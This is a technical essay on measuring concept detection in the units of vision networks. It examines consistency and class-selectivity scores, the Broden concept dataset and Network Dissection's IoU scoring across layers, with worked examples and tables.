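A newer score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), doesn't need class labels. It uses a separate pretrained network, called an *encoder*, to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then averages the similarity of these lists over all pairs of different images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the unit. This score doesn't require a fixed number of top images, and it never compares an image with itself. But the choice of encoder now affects the score,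 as the choice of σ did. For the same units in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the average score was about 0.01 with one encoder and 0.48 with another.

The human test of this score measured only consistency. People saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 pairs, the majority choice matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% for pairs with nearly equal scores and above 90% for pairs with very different scores. All the units came from the last layers of two networks or from autoencoders trained on those layers, so the test doesn't show how well the score matches human judgement for colour units in early layers.

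Researchers can also ask a model that processes both images and text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives such a model a unit's top 20 images, with maps of where the unit is active, and asks whether the unit responds to one visual feature or several unrelated ones. The model also gives a short description, which can be "yellow" even though ImageNet has no such class.

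## Why the score is low for accurate colour and texture units

A unit that responded to every yellow image and to no others would detect yellow perfectly, yet its consistency score would be close to the bottom of the scale. The score depends on which ImageNet classes the yellow images belong to, and making the unit more accurate cannot change those classes.

### The score of a faultless unit

Suppose a unit is active for an image exactly when the image contains some concept k. The share of its images that belongs to class i is then

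p_i = Pr(image belongs to class i | image activates the unit) = Pr(image belongs to class i | image contains k)

Call the last probability q_i. It describes the photographs and their labels, so it is the same for every network. Since p equals q, the unit's score is

p^T A p = q^T A q

For "yellow", q covers bananas, lemons, school buses and many other classes. A unit that detects yellow perfectly scores q^T A q in any layer of any network.

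Under Dong and colleagues' 2019 definition, this unit's consistency with "yellow" is 1, but the score excludes this value because yellow is not an ImageNet class. If yellow were added to the list of classes, with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to every other class, it would add 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 to the unit's score, raising a score of 0.01, for example, to 1.01.

Real units make mistakes. Let s be the share of a unit's images that contain k, and let r be the class distribution of the rest. If the images that contain k still follow q, then p = s·q + (1 − s)·r, and the score is

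s² q^T A q + 2s(1 − s) q^T A r + (1 − s)² r^T A r

When the mistakes are scattered thinly over unrelated classes, the last two terms are close to zero and the score is roughly s² times that of a faultless unit. Mistakes that all come from one class can raise the score. Suppose a yellow unit's 500 images include 50 tabby cats, none of them yellow, and the other 450 come evenly from 100 unrelated classes. Its score is 100 × 0.009² + 0.1² = 0.018, nearly double the 0.010 it would get if all 500 images were spread evenly over the 100 classes. So q^T A q limits the score a unit can reach through accuracy, but a unit that makes mistakes can exceed it.

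The derivation also assumes that the unit responds equally to all yellow images, which its top images can't confirm. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) points out that if a filter's ten strongest images all show cats, its response to other cats is still unknown. Similarly, a unit that responded only to yellow vehicles would have only yellow top images, but they would come from fewer classes, so its score would be higher. Ranking images by response may also favour vivid yellow, which probably occurs in fewer classes than yellow in general. This may be why the real yellow unit in VGG-16 scored as high as 0.05.

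Texture units have the same problem. Suppose a perfectly accurate fur unit responds equally to all 218 mammal classes, and each class has nine others with the same WordNet parent. With σ = 1, the unit's score is (1/218) × (1 + 9 × 0.135), or about 0.010. The score is low because most pairs of mammal classes are too far apart in the WordNet tree to count as related.

### A faultless unit compared with two worse ones

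Consider three hypothetical units, each with 500 top images and σ = 1:

- A faultless yellow unit has five images from each of 100 unrelated classes. Each share is 0.01, so the score is 100 × 0.01² = 0.010.
- An unreliable dog unit has 300 images spread evenly over ten breeds with the same parent, and 200 images from 200 unrelated classes. The dogs contribute 0.6² × 0.22 = 0.080 and the others 200 × 0.002² = 0.0008, for a score of about 0.08.
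- A polysemantic unit has 50 images from each of five related dog breeds and five related kinds of vehicle. Pairs from the same class contribute 0.10. Another 40 terms pair two different breeds or two different vehicles, and these add 40 × 0.01 × 0.135 = 0.054, for a score of about 0.15.

| Unit | Images that show its main concept | Score, σ = 0.5 | Score, σ = 1 | Score, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
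| Faultless yellow unit | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unreliable dog unit | 60% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Dogs and vehicles | 50% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The scores rank the units in the opposite order to the share of images that show their main concept, and changing σ doesn't correct this. The polysemantic unit scores close to the real bird unit's 0.17. If its vehicles were replaced with five related cat classes, 4 links from the dogs, its score would still be about 0.15 with σ = 1, although cats and dogs both have fur.

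A low score also doesn't show that a unit responds to many things. Suppose we replaced each of the yellow unit's 500 images with another photograph of the same class that contains no yellow, such as a green banana for a ripe one or a white van for a yellow one. The new images would have no colour in common, and might have nothing else in common. But the labels would be unchanged, so p would be too, and the score would still be 0.010. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the unit responds to one widespread concept or to a mixture of unrelated ones.

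### Colour selectivity and class selectivity in VGG-M

Rafegas and colleagues measured a low-level property and a label-based property of the same units in VGG-M. For each unit, they collected up to 100 image patches that activated it most strongly, each the size of the unit's receptive field. They averaged these patches pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those with stronger activation. The average keeps a colour pattern that every patch shares, such as blue on the left and yellow on the right, but tends towards grey if the patches differ in colour.

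The colour selectivity index measures how colourful this average is. It uses a colour space in which one axis, b, stands for brightness and the others for pairs of opposite colours. The direction in which the pixels of the average vary most is v. The index is the angle between v and b as a fraction of a right angle:

α = (1/90) · arccos( b · v / (|b| |v|) )

with the angle in degrees. An average whose pixels differ only in brightness has an index of 0, and one whose pixels differ only in colour has an index of 1. Pixels on which the patches agree count for more. The index therefore rewards a unit for responding to the same colours each time, whatever objects they belong to.

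The class selectivity index uses the ImageNet labels of the same patches. If N patches come from M different classes, then

γ = (N − M) / (N − 1)

With N = 100, a unit's index is 1 if all its patches come from one class, 0.81 if they come from twenty classes, 0.61 if they come from forty, and 0 if every patch comes from a different class. Rafegas and colleagues define M as the smallest number of classes that account for a chosen fraction of the unit's activation. A fraction below 1 could leave out stray images, but they set it to 1, so a class with one weak image counts as much as a class with fifty strong ones.

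The two indexes change in opposite directions with depth:

| Layer of VGG-M | Units in the layer | Colour-selective units | Class-selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 40% | none |
| 2 | 256 | 30% | almost none |
| 3 | 512 | about 20% | 5% quite selective |
| 4 | 512 | about 20% | more than in layer 3 |
| 5 | 512 | about 20% | over 50% with an index above 0.6 |

In the fifth layer, 20% of units have patches from fewer than 20 classes. The main exception in the early layers is the second-layer unit selective for digital clocks. Rafegas and colleagues report similar results for two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S.

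The share of colour-selective units falls with depth. The paper concludes that their number falls, but it rises from about 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and about 100 in each of the others, because the layers grow. The share better describes a typical unit, and it shows that the trend in selectivity depends on the property measured. A study that used only class labels would find that selectivity increases with depth, while one that used only colour would find that it decreases.

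A unit can score high on both the colour and class indexes, like the fourth-layer unit Rafegas and colleagues found that responds to red mushrooms. Some of the colour selectivity in deep layers probably comes from objects with a typical colour. A unit can also score low on both indexes without being a mixture. For example, a unit that responds only to vertical black and white stripes has no colour preference, and its images may come from dozens of classes. Rafegas and colleagues propose further indexes for shape, texture and object parts, which would cover such cases.

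### Other indexes based on class labels

The three hypothetical units rank in the same order on the class selectivity index as on the consistency score. The polysemantic unit's images cover ten classes, giving an index of 0.91. A random sample of 100 images from the dog unit's collection would cover about 50 classes, giving 0.51, and a sample of the same size from the yellow unit's collection would cover about 67, giving 0.33.

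Sadeghi measured how evenly a unit's top 100 images spread over the classes by dividing flatness, a form of entropy, by the Gini index. The Gini index is high when a few classes supply most of the images. This ratio is the unit's "multi-faceted degree", and one of the example units with a high degree is in the first layer of VGG-16. Filters in that layer cover only 3 × 3 pixels, and each responds most to patches that resemble its weights, so such a unit can hardly detect several unrelated concepts.

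Another common index uses a unit's activity on all the test images instead of its top images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, averaged each unit's activation map into one number per image and then averaged those numbers within each class. Their index is

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the mean for the class with the highest activity and μ_rest is the mean for all the other classes. If a unit is equally active for all classes, the index is 0, and if it is active for only one, the index is 1. A unit that detects edges reliably would be near 0, because nearly every photograph contains edges.

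Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class also scores low on class selectivity. They therefore also measured *mutual information*, which is how much a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's values, lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information. Low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that a unit carries little information, even about the class.

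In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) applied the same index throughout ResNet-50, a classifier with four successive groups of layers. They trained ten copies on ImageNet and measured them on the 50,000 validation images after every pass through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups at the start of training. It soon fell in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

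However, class selectivity fell with depth within the first group of layers, stayed about the same within the second, and rose within the third and fourth. So the mean-activity index also gives high values near the output, but it doesn't reproduce the pattern that Rafegas and colleagues found in the early layers of VGG-M. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear because both the networks and the indexes differ.

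Precision can measure something different when class labels replace human descriptions. When Zhou and colleagues measured a unit's precision, people could choose any theme for its top 60 images, including a colour. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) approximated this with the largest share of the 60 images that came from one ImageNet class. The faultless yellow unit would have a precision close to 1 under the original method but about 0.05 under the approximation, because 60 images drawn from 100 classes would rarely include more than three or four of any one class.

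This matters less for the layers that Gale and colleagues studied, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the two layers after it. There they found the opposite problem, that precision and the mean-activity index made units look more selective for objects than they were. The units that seemed most selective either missed many images of their class or responded to many images of other classes.

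A poor match between labels and units can also raise a score artificially. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests labels for units of a ResNet50v2 by comparing a unit's response to a label with its highest and lowest responses across all the candidate labels. In the first two of the network's four blocks, random labels scored close to 0.5. The paper suggests that the candidate labels may not suit those layers, so each unit responded similarly to all of them and random labels scored too high. The candidates came from three datasets, including ImageNet and one that covers colours and textures as well as objects, so adding some low-level labels may not be enough to fix the mismatch.

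### Whether low class selectivity is a defect

In the early layers, class-selective units seem to do less for the network than other units, so a low class-based score there may not matter. Ranadive and colleagues switched off units in trained ResNet-50s and measured the loss of accuracy. In the first three groups of layers, switching off the most class-selective units first reduced accuracy less than switching off units in random order. In the last group it reduced accuracy more, as one would expect so close to the output.

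Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed class selectivity during training by adding a term to the objective that penalised or rewarded a high mean-activity index. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), a moderate penalty lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, even at the smallest strength they tried. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy.

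Leavitt and Morcos also restricted the penalty or reward to the first three layers or the last three, with similar results. These experiments show that a network can work as well or better when its units are less selective for classes, so low class selectivity is not in itself a sign of poor units. They don't show how well each unit detects a colour or a texture.

### The case for the score as a measure of level

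Dong and colleagues can reply that they designed the score in 2017 to measure level as well as consistency. They argued that colours and textures occur in images of many classes, while objects and their parts occur in only a few. A unit whose images come from a few related classes should therefore consistently detect something high-level. On this view, a unit that detects yellow scores low because yellow is a low-level concept, and the score works as intended. The volunteers' choices also agreed with the score for most pairs of units.

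This is a good answer to the objection that the yellow unit's score is a mistake. But it means that anyone checking whether a unit is consistent also has to find out separately whether its concept is low-level or high-level.

The score is also an unreliable measure of level because it depends on which classes ImageNet includes. Rafegas and colleagues found units in VGG-M that respond to dog faces and others that respond to human faces. Both concepts are object parts and so equally high-level. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a dog-face unit's list can consist of closely related classes. But it has hardly any classes for people, so human faces appear in photographs labelled "cowboy hat", "sunglasses" or "trombone". A unit that detects human faces perfectly could therefore score close to the yellow unit.

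Dong and colleagues used the score to measure the level of units from every convolutional layer of three networks in a study of adversarial images. For each unit, they compared the classes of the ordinary photographs that activated it most with both the original classes of its top adversarial images and the wrong classes that the network was meant to assign to them. As the score rose, agreement with the original classes fell and agreement with the intended wrong classes increased. They concluded that units for high-level concepts respond to patches typical of the class that the network predicts, rather than to the objects in the image.

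That result is informative about units whose images come from few classes. Low-scoring units are harder to interpret because they may include both early units that detect one colour and later units that respond to mixtures. Adversarial changes might affect these two kinds quite differently, and averaging all units with the same low score would hide the difference.

### Which comparisons remain valid

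The scores of two units can be compared fairly when the units respond to similar concepts and their mistakes are scattered over many classes. A faultless dog unit with ten sibling breeds scores 0.22, while the unreliable one scores 0.08. The square root of 0.08/0.22 is 0.6, the share of the unreliable unit's images that show dogs. Someone who knows what a faultless unit would score for a concept can therefore estimate another unit's accuracy from its score.

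The same comparison is much less reliable for colours. If 40% of the yellow unit's images came from 200 unrelated classes, its score would fall from 0.010 to 0.0044. This drop is large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms, so a small cluster of mistakes in one class could easily outweigh it, as the tabby cats did. Two yellow units with similar scores may therefore differ a good deal in accuracy.

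Comparing units in the same layer of two networks is safer than comparing units in different layers, though the units may still detect different kinds of concept. In 2019, Dong and colleagues compared only last convolutional layers, before and after *adversarial training*, in which a network also learns from adversarial images. The average score of ResNet-18's units fell slightly for ordinary photographs, from 0.0261 to 0.0251, but rose for adversarial images, from 0.0133 to 0.0206. Dong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that training made the units more consistent.

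They also matched units to concepts with Broden, an annotated dataset that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. Among ordinary images, the share of ResNet-18 units that matched a texture rose from 12.7% to 21.3%, while the share that matched an object stayed at 33.8%. More texture units would tend to lower the average score even if every unit stayed as consistent as before, so the slight fall for ordinary photographs isn't evidence that the units became less consistent. Before adversarial training, the average score was 0.0296 for VGG-16 and 0.0162 for AlexNet. Part of this gap is probably because 34.6% of VGG-16's units matched an object, compared with 17.2% of AlexNet's.

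Comparisons between early and late layers are the least reliable, because the mix of concepts changes most between them. For example, two layers could both consist entirely of units that detect their concepts perfectly. In the early layer, 80% of the units detect colours, with a score of 0.010 each, and 20% detect groups of related animals, with a score of 0.22 each. In the late layer, the proportions are reversed. The average score would be about 0.05 in the early layer and 0.18 in the late one, more than three times as high, even though the units in both layers are equally accurate.

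People show no such gap when they judge units directly. Bau and colleagues report that, among AlexNet units that raters had found interpretable, a second group accepted the human descriptions of 82% in the first convolutional layer and 91% in the fifth. A researcher would need to know q for each unit's concept to correct the scores for the difference in concepts. That requires knowing which images contain yellow, stripes or fur, which ImageNet's labels don't record.

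## How to choose concepts at several levels, from colour to scene

To find out whether a unit detects yellow, a researcher needs images labelled for yellow. A *concept dataset*, which many papers call a probe dataset, is a set of images labelled with the concepts being tested. The choice of concepts limits what a study can find, just as ImageNet's classes limit the consistency score, so a poor choice can also understate what early layers detect.

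Units at every depth have a fair chance of matching a concept only if the dataset has concepts at every level. The labels should also be independent of object class, so that "yellow" covers ripe bananas and school buses but not green bananas. Where possible, the annotation should mark individual pixels, because an early unit responds to a small patch, while a whole photograph of a street contains most colours. Each concept also needs enough images, because with only ten, one chance match changes the result by ten percentage points.

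### What Broden contains

Bau and colleagues built the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or *Broden*, to test units against both low-level and high-level concepts. It combines five earlier datasets and adds colour labels:

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | generated by a program | 59,250 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
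| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Part | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE | 854 |
| Object | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 |

These counts add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197, perhaps because some names belong to more than one category.

The five datasets used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym until each concept corresponded to one English word. They ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and dropped position words such as "left" and "top". They kept only labels with at least ten images.

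One pixel can have several labels. For example, Pascal-Part has a label for the left front leg of a cat, and if a pixel there is black, Broden labels it "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit that is active at that pixel could be detecting any of the three, but the rest of the dataset helps to show which. A unit for black should also be active on black cars, while a unit for legs should also be active on white legs.

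The colour labels required no annotators, because a program gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names, based on research into how people name colours. Unlike ImageNet's labels, these names depend on the pixels rather than the object. The location of the colour is essential. Broden has 63,305 images, according to *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), and the average colour occurs in about 94% of them, so knowing only that an image contains yellow somewhere would be almost useless.

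### What Broden lacks at the low-level end

Broden's texture labels are much less precise than its colour labels, because each applies to a whole image. Only images from the Describable Textures Dataset have them, and most of those are close-ups of a surface. A striped shirt in an ADE street scene, for example, has labels for its colours and for the person wearing it, but none for the stripes.

Whole-image labels also understate how well a texture unit detects its texture. The usual test measures *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the unit's active region and the labelled region, divided by the total area they cover. If a texture label covers a whole image and the unit is active over a fifth of it, the IoU for that image is 0.2, even though the unit is active only on the texture.

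Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* that OpenSurfaces leaves some image regions without a material label. A unit that responds to unlabelled wood can therefore lose credit for a correct response.

Broden has 58 names for colours and textures, compared with 1,286 for scenes, objects and parts. Some imbalance is natural, since there are more kinds of object than basic colours, but it matters when a study measures a layer by how many different concepts its units match. Broden has only 11 colours, so colour units can add at most 11 to that number, however many of them a layer has. Dorszewski and colleagues saw this kind of repetition in a vision transformer, a non-convolutional image network, where their method labelled 19 first-layer units "green".

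Broden's most serious gap is that it has no labels for edges, orientations, curves or spatial frequencies (how fine or coarse a pattern is). The six-step scale that Zhou and colleagues used in 2014 could cover horizontal lines because people wrote the descriptions themselves. In Broden, a unit that detects horizontal lines can only match another concept, such as "crosswalk", or none. Most first-layer units in InceptionV1 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast units, and Broden has no label for either. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing, and they found that Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of AlexNet's interpretable first-layer units well.

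Other networks have similar early concepts. *FaCT* (2025) gives examples of concepts from an early layer of a DenseNet-121 classifier, including red dots, curves, tiles and small animal legs. Broden has a concept for the red in red dots, but none for curves. The examples from a late layer include baby faces and shorelines, but also red surfaces, so a dataset needs low-level concepts for late layers too.

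A researcher could fill part of the gap the way Broden handles colour. A program can measure the orientation and fineness of the pattern around each pixel and turn the measurements into labels such as "horizontal edge" or "fine detail". These labels would not depend on object class and would cover every image. But if the program used filters very similar to the network's, a match would show only that the filters are alike.

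Xiao and colleagues wanted to train a network to label every pixel, but found that the number of examples in Broden varied too much between classes. Their version, Broden+, keeps only objects that appear in at least 50 images and cover at least 50,000 pixels. It also merges similar materials, such as stone and concrete, and reduces the scenes to 365. Broden+ has 57,095 images with 335 objects, 152 parts, 26 materials and the same 47 textures. The filtering makes rare objects less of a problem, but Broden+ adds no low-level concepts and drops the colour labels.

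### Why WordNet's broader terms don't help

WordNet links every ImageNet class to more general terms, and *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) adds these terms to get concepts at several levels. It calls "Husky" low-level and "animal" high-level, but these levels are only heights in the WordNet tree, and both terms name kinds of object.

A more general term covers more objects without describing how any of them look. "Dog" applies to some ImageNet images, "animal" to many more, and "entity" to all of them. The label "entity" therefore provides no information about a unit that detects yellow, because it also applies to every image that doesn't activate the unit.

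Fur is a more favourable case, because "mammal" covers most of the furry things in ImageNet. But the label also includes whales and leaves out teddy bears, so a unit that detected fur perfectly would seem to miss some mammals and respond wrongly to some toys. No general term matches yellow or horizontal lines as closely as "mammal" matches fur.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that broader terms would leave early layers at a disadvantage. For each concept, they trained a classifier to recognise it from the values of a layer's units. In VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, "mammal" became easier to distinguish from other concepts in higher layers, even though it is a more general term than "Husky".

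They also found that some units contributed to both "bird" and "car", and that their bird classifier responded to car wheels. The resemblance is presumably visual, and no WordNet term above "bird" and "car" would describe it. Dorszewski and colleagues cite similar evidence from Vielhaben and colleagues, who found that concepts in vision transformers fitted WordNet's categories poorly in the early and middle layers and better in the last layer.

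Broader terms are still useful for summarising results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* labels units and then groups them by parent category, so three units for horns count towards "head" and then "body parts". This works because the vocabulary already included colours and textures, which have their own parent categories.

### How the choice of images changes the result

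Even with suitable concepts, the names that units receive depend on the images used to assign them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by changing only the dataset. They took a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and matched its units with concepts twice, once using ADE20K (Broden's ADE), with 19,733 images, and once using Pascal, with 10,103. Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and parts.

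The comparison covered 123 units that had a match above the usual IoU threshold of 0.04 in both ADE20K and Pascal. The names from the two datasets were very different for 60 of these units according to the main text and 69 according to the appendix, about half in either case. One unit matched "pool table" in ADE20K and "horse" in Pascal. Other pairs of names were compatible, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

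A polysemantic unit could correctly receive two different names. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only seven of the 69 units exceeded the threshold for both of their names, so polysemantic units explain few of the differences.

Some names may be substitutes for a concept that the dataset lacks. In the full list of results, seven units match "pool table" in ADE20K, but in Pascal the same seven match airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) also found "pool table" when they used ADE20K to examine a network trained to recognise bird species, in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. They regard it as a false match, since pool tables have nothing to do with the network's task. These units may respond to something simpler that pool tables have, perhaps a large area of plain colour.

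Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the names changed because the two datasets differ so much. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's tend to show the whole room. The choice of dataset also affected a method that combines many units in a layer to represent each concept as a direction. For 32 fairly common concepts, both datasets gave directions that recognised the concept well. Yet the average similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical.

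They recommend a concept dataset similar to the network's training images. To measure the similarity, they retrained only the network's final layer on the concept dataset's images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20K appears closer to the training images, though still far from equivalent.

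The study covered only objects and parts in the network's penultimate layer, so it doesn't show how much the names of early units would change. Colour names may be more stable, because almost any large collection of photographs contains plenty of every colour. Texture names could be less stable, since textures usually come from a small set of special images.

### What newer studies use

Broden is still in use. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) sorts directions in the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 by Broden category, and lists none that match a colour with any of four methods. Dorszewski and colleagues add the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to Broden's, and take their labels from 20,000 common English words instead of the annotations. This much larger vocabulary doesn't remove the imbalance. Of the 1,450 words their method assigned with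 enough confidence, 45 were colours, 74 were textures or materials, and 449 were objects or machines.

Other studies replace human annotators with a network that labels pixels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) used a network from Xiao and colleagues, along with a table that converts pixel values to colour names. The labels cover 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours, but no textures. Of the parts, 1,340 are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object (4 × 335). The labels are not very accurate, with an average IoU against human annotation of 54.2% for materials and only 23.4% for objects.

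That network could label only the concepts it had learned in training. La Rosa and Gilpin use *open-vocabulary segmentation*, in which the researcher supplies a list of words and a model labels each pixel with the word that fits best. With a separate list for each level, the same pixel can be labelled both "yellow" and "banana".

For a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the segmentation model's labels worked about as well as ADE20K's human labels. Among the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with the human ones, although only 56% of the concept names were the same. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to match the remaining names through WordNet's broader terms, but could unify only 4% of the concepts. They tested only the last convolutional layer, and they say segmentation models still need to improve at segmenting patterns. The method therefore makes it easy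 to add object concepts but doesn't yet solve the problem of choosing concepts for early layers.

Researchers can also add missing words to the list after seeing the results. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that seemed to detect shop windows but had matched "trade name". Adding the missing words improved the match. They argue that this is safe because the method discards any new word that fits worse than the old ones. However, a longer list can never lower a unit's best score, so adding words mainly for late units, whose concepts are easier to recognise, will widen the gap between late and early layers.

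Generated images can supply examples of concepts that no dataset covers. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose names for a unit from its top images, then generate new images from each name and measure how often these activate the unit. For one ResNet-18 unit, images of "curly dense coat" activated it 98% of the time and images of "small round beards" only 26%, although both names came from the unit's top images. For a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 85.7% with Broden's names and 86.3% with about 3,000 common words, so the larger vocabulary made little difference.

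Ji and colleagues examine only late units, because they think early ones do less to help people understand a network. An image generator given the word "yellow" has to draw some yellow object, and a unit might respond to the object rather than the colour. For simple properties, a researcher could avoid this by drawing plain colours, edges and gratings.

### How to choose

Researchers should choose the concept vocabulary based on the earliest layer they study. The Broden dataset is a reasonable start for layers whose units respond mostly to colours, textures and objects. If a layer consists mainly of edge and colour-contrast units, researchers should add labels for edges and colour contrast or leave the layer out of the comparison. They should test every layer against the same full list of concepts and finalise that list before anyone looks at the units.

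Each concept needs enough images, and Xiao and colleagues' minimum of 50 is more cautious than Broden's ten. Even with enough images, a concept may have no detector because the whole layer provides too little information to recognise it. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers on the combined units of a late ResNet18 layer, most of Broden's concepts were much harder to recognise than the scene classes.

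The images should resemble the network's training images, and the retraining test can show whether they do. For an ImageNet classifier, ADE's images of rooms and streets may be a poor substitute for photographs centred on one object. Adding ImageNet images helps only if their colours and textures are also labelled, by program or by hand.

The analysis is also worth repeating with a second dataset. The names of individual units will probably change, as they did for Ramaswamy and colleagues. If the proportions of colour, texture and object units in each layer stay similar, a comparison between layers can still be sound even when many of the names are unreliable.

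## How to score units at any depth against the concept dataset

Bau and colleagues published Broden together with a method for using it, Network Dissection. They test each unit as a detector that marks the pixels showing some concept, such as "red" or "dog". A program compares the pixels a unit marks with the pixels that have each label, and names the unit after the label that matches best. The method works the same way in every convolutional layer. It requires no training, only running the images through the network.

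However, the score penalises very common concepts more than moderately rare ones, and the most common concepts in Broden are colours. Replacing ImageNet labels with Network Dissection can therefore still understate concept detection in the early layers.

### The procedure

For each unit u, the steps are:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the activation threshold T_u, the value that 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every location in every image.
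3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image by *bilinear interpolation*, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. Each value goes at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_u. These pixels are the unit's active region, M_u.
5. Compare the active region with the labelled region L_c of every concept c by computing their IoU.
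6. Call the unit a *detector* of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this cutoff, keep the one with the highest IoU.
7. For the whole layer, count the detectors in each category and the number of distinct concepts they detect.

The IoU in step 5 is

IoU(u, c) = Σ |M_u ∩ L_c| / Σ |M_u ∪ L_c|

where the bars count pixels. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels in all, a concept covers 3,000, and 500 pixels belong to both, the two regions together cover 3,500 pixels and the IoU is 0.14. The program adds up the pixels over all the images before dividing, so an image with a large labelled region has more influence than one with a small region.

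The sums include only images with at least one label in the same category as c. Without this rule, correct responses in images that have no texture labels would lower a texture unit's score.

Each unit needs its own activation threshold because the values of different units are on different scales. As a result, every unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, whether its concept is common or rare. (Enlarging the maps can change this share slightly.)

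### Results by layer

Zhou and colleagues, in their longer account of the method, give counts for each layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The counts cover units for which people confirmed a written description, rather than units that passed the 0.04 cutoff:

| Layer | Units in the layer | Confirmed units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
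| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In the first layer, 55 of the 57 confirmed units detect colours or textures, as do 98 of the 126 in the second. By the third layer, object detectors outnumber texture detectors. In the fifth, 130 of the 194 units detect objects or parts, and 35 detect colours or textures.

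Bau and colleagues report the same progression when the program assigns the names, both in this network and in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The network trained on scenes had more detectors for high-level concepts. Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to VGG-16, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and again found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers.

The training task also affects which low-level detectors appear. Bau and colleagues tested the last convolutional layers of several networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Almost none of the units in a network trained to add colour to greyscale images detected colours. This is expected if the method measures something about the network, since a network that never receives colours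 as input can't learn to detect them.

The number of distinct concepts depends partly on the layer's size. When Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units, its units matched many more distinct concepts, although the network classified scenes about as well as before. Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five kinds of network and found the largest number of distinct concepts in ResNet, but the largest number per unit in VGG. A comparison between AlexNet's first layer, with 96 units, and its third, with 384, should therefore use shares as well as counts.

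### Why common colours score low

A unit that marks only 0.5% of all pixels can't have a high IoU with a concept that covers a much larger share. Let t be the share of pixels that the unit marks and f the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than t, and the combined area can't be smaller than f. If f is larger than t, then

IoU ≤ t / f = 0.005 / f

This ceiling follows from the definition of IoU and applies even to a unit that marks nothing but its concept.

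A unit's *precision* for a concept, p, is here the share of its active region that shows the concept. The overlap is then t · p, and

IoU = t·p / (t + f − t·p)

Solving for p gives the precision that a unit needs to reach the 0.04 cutoff:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
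| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

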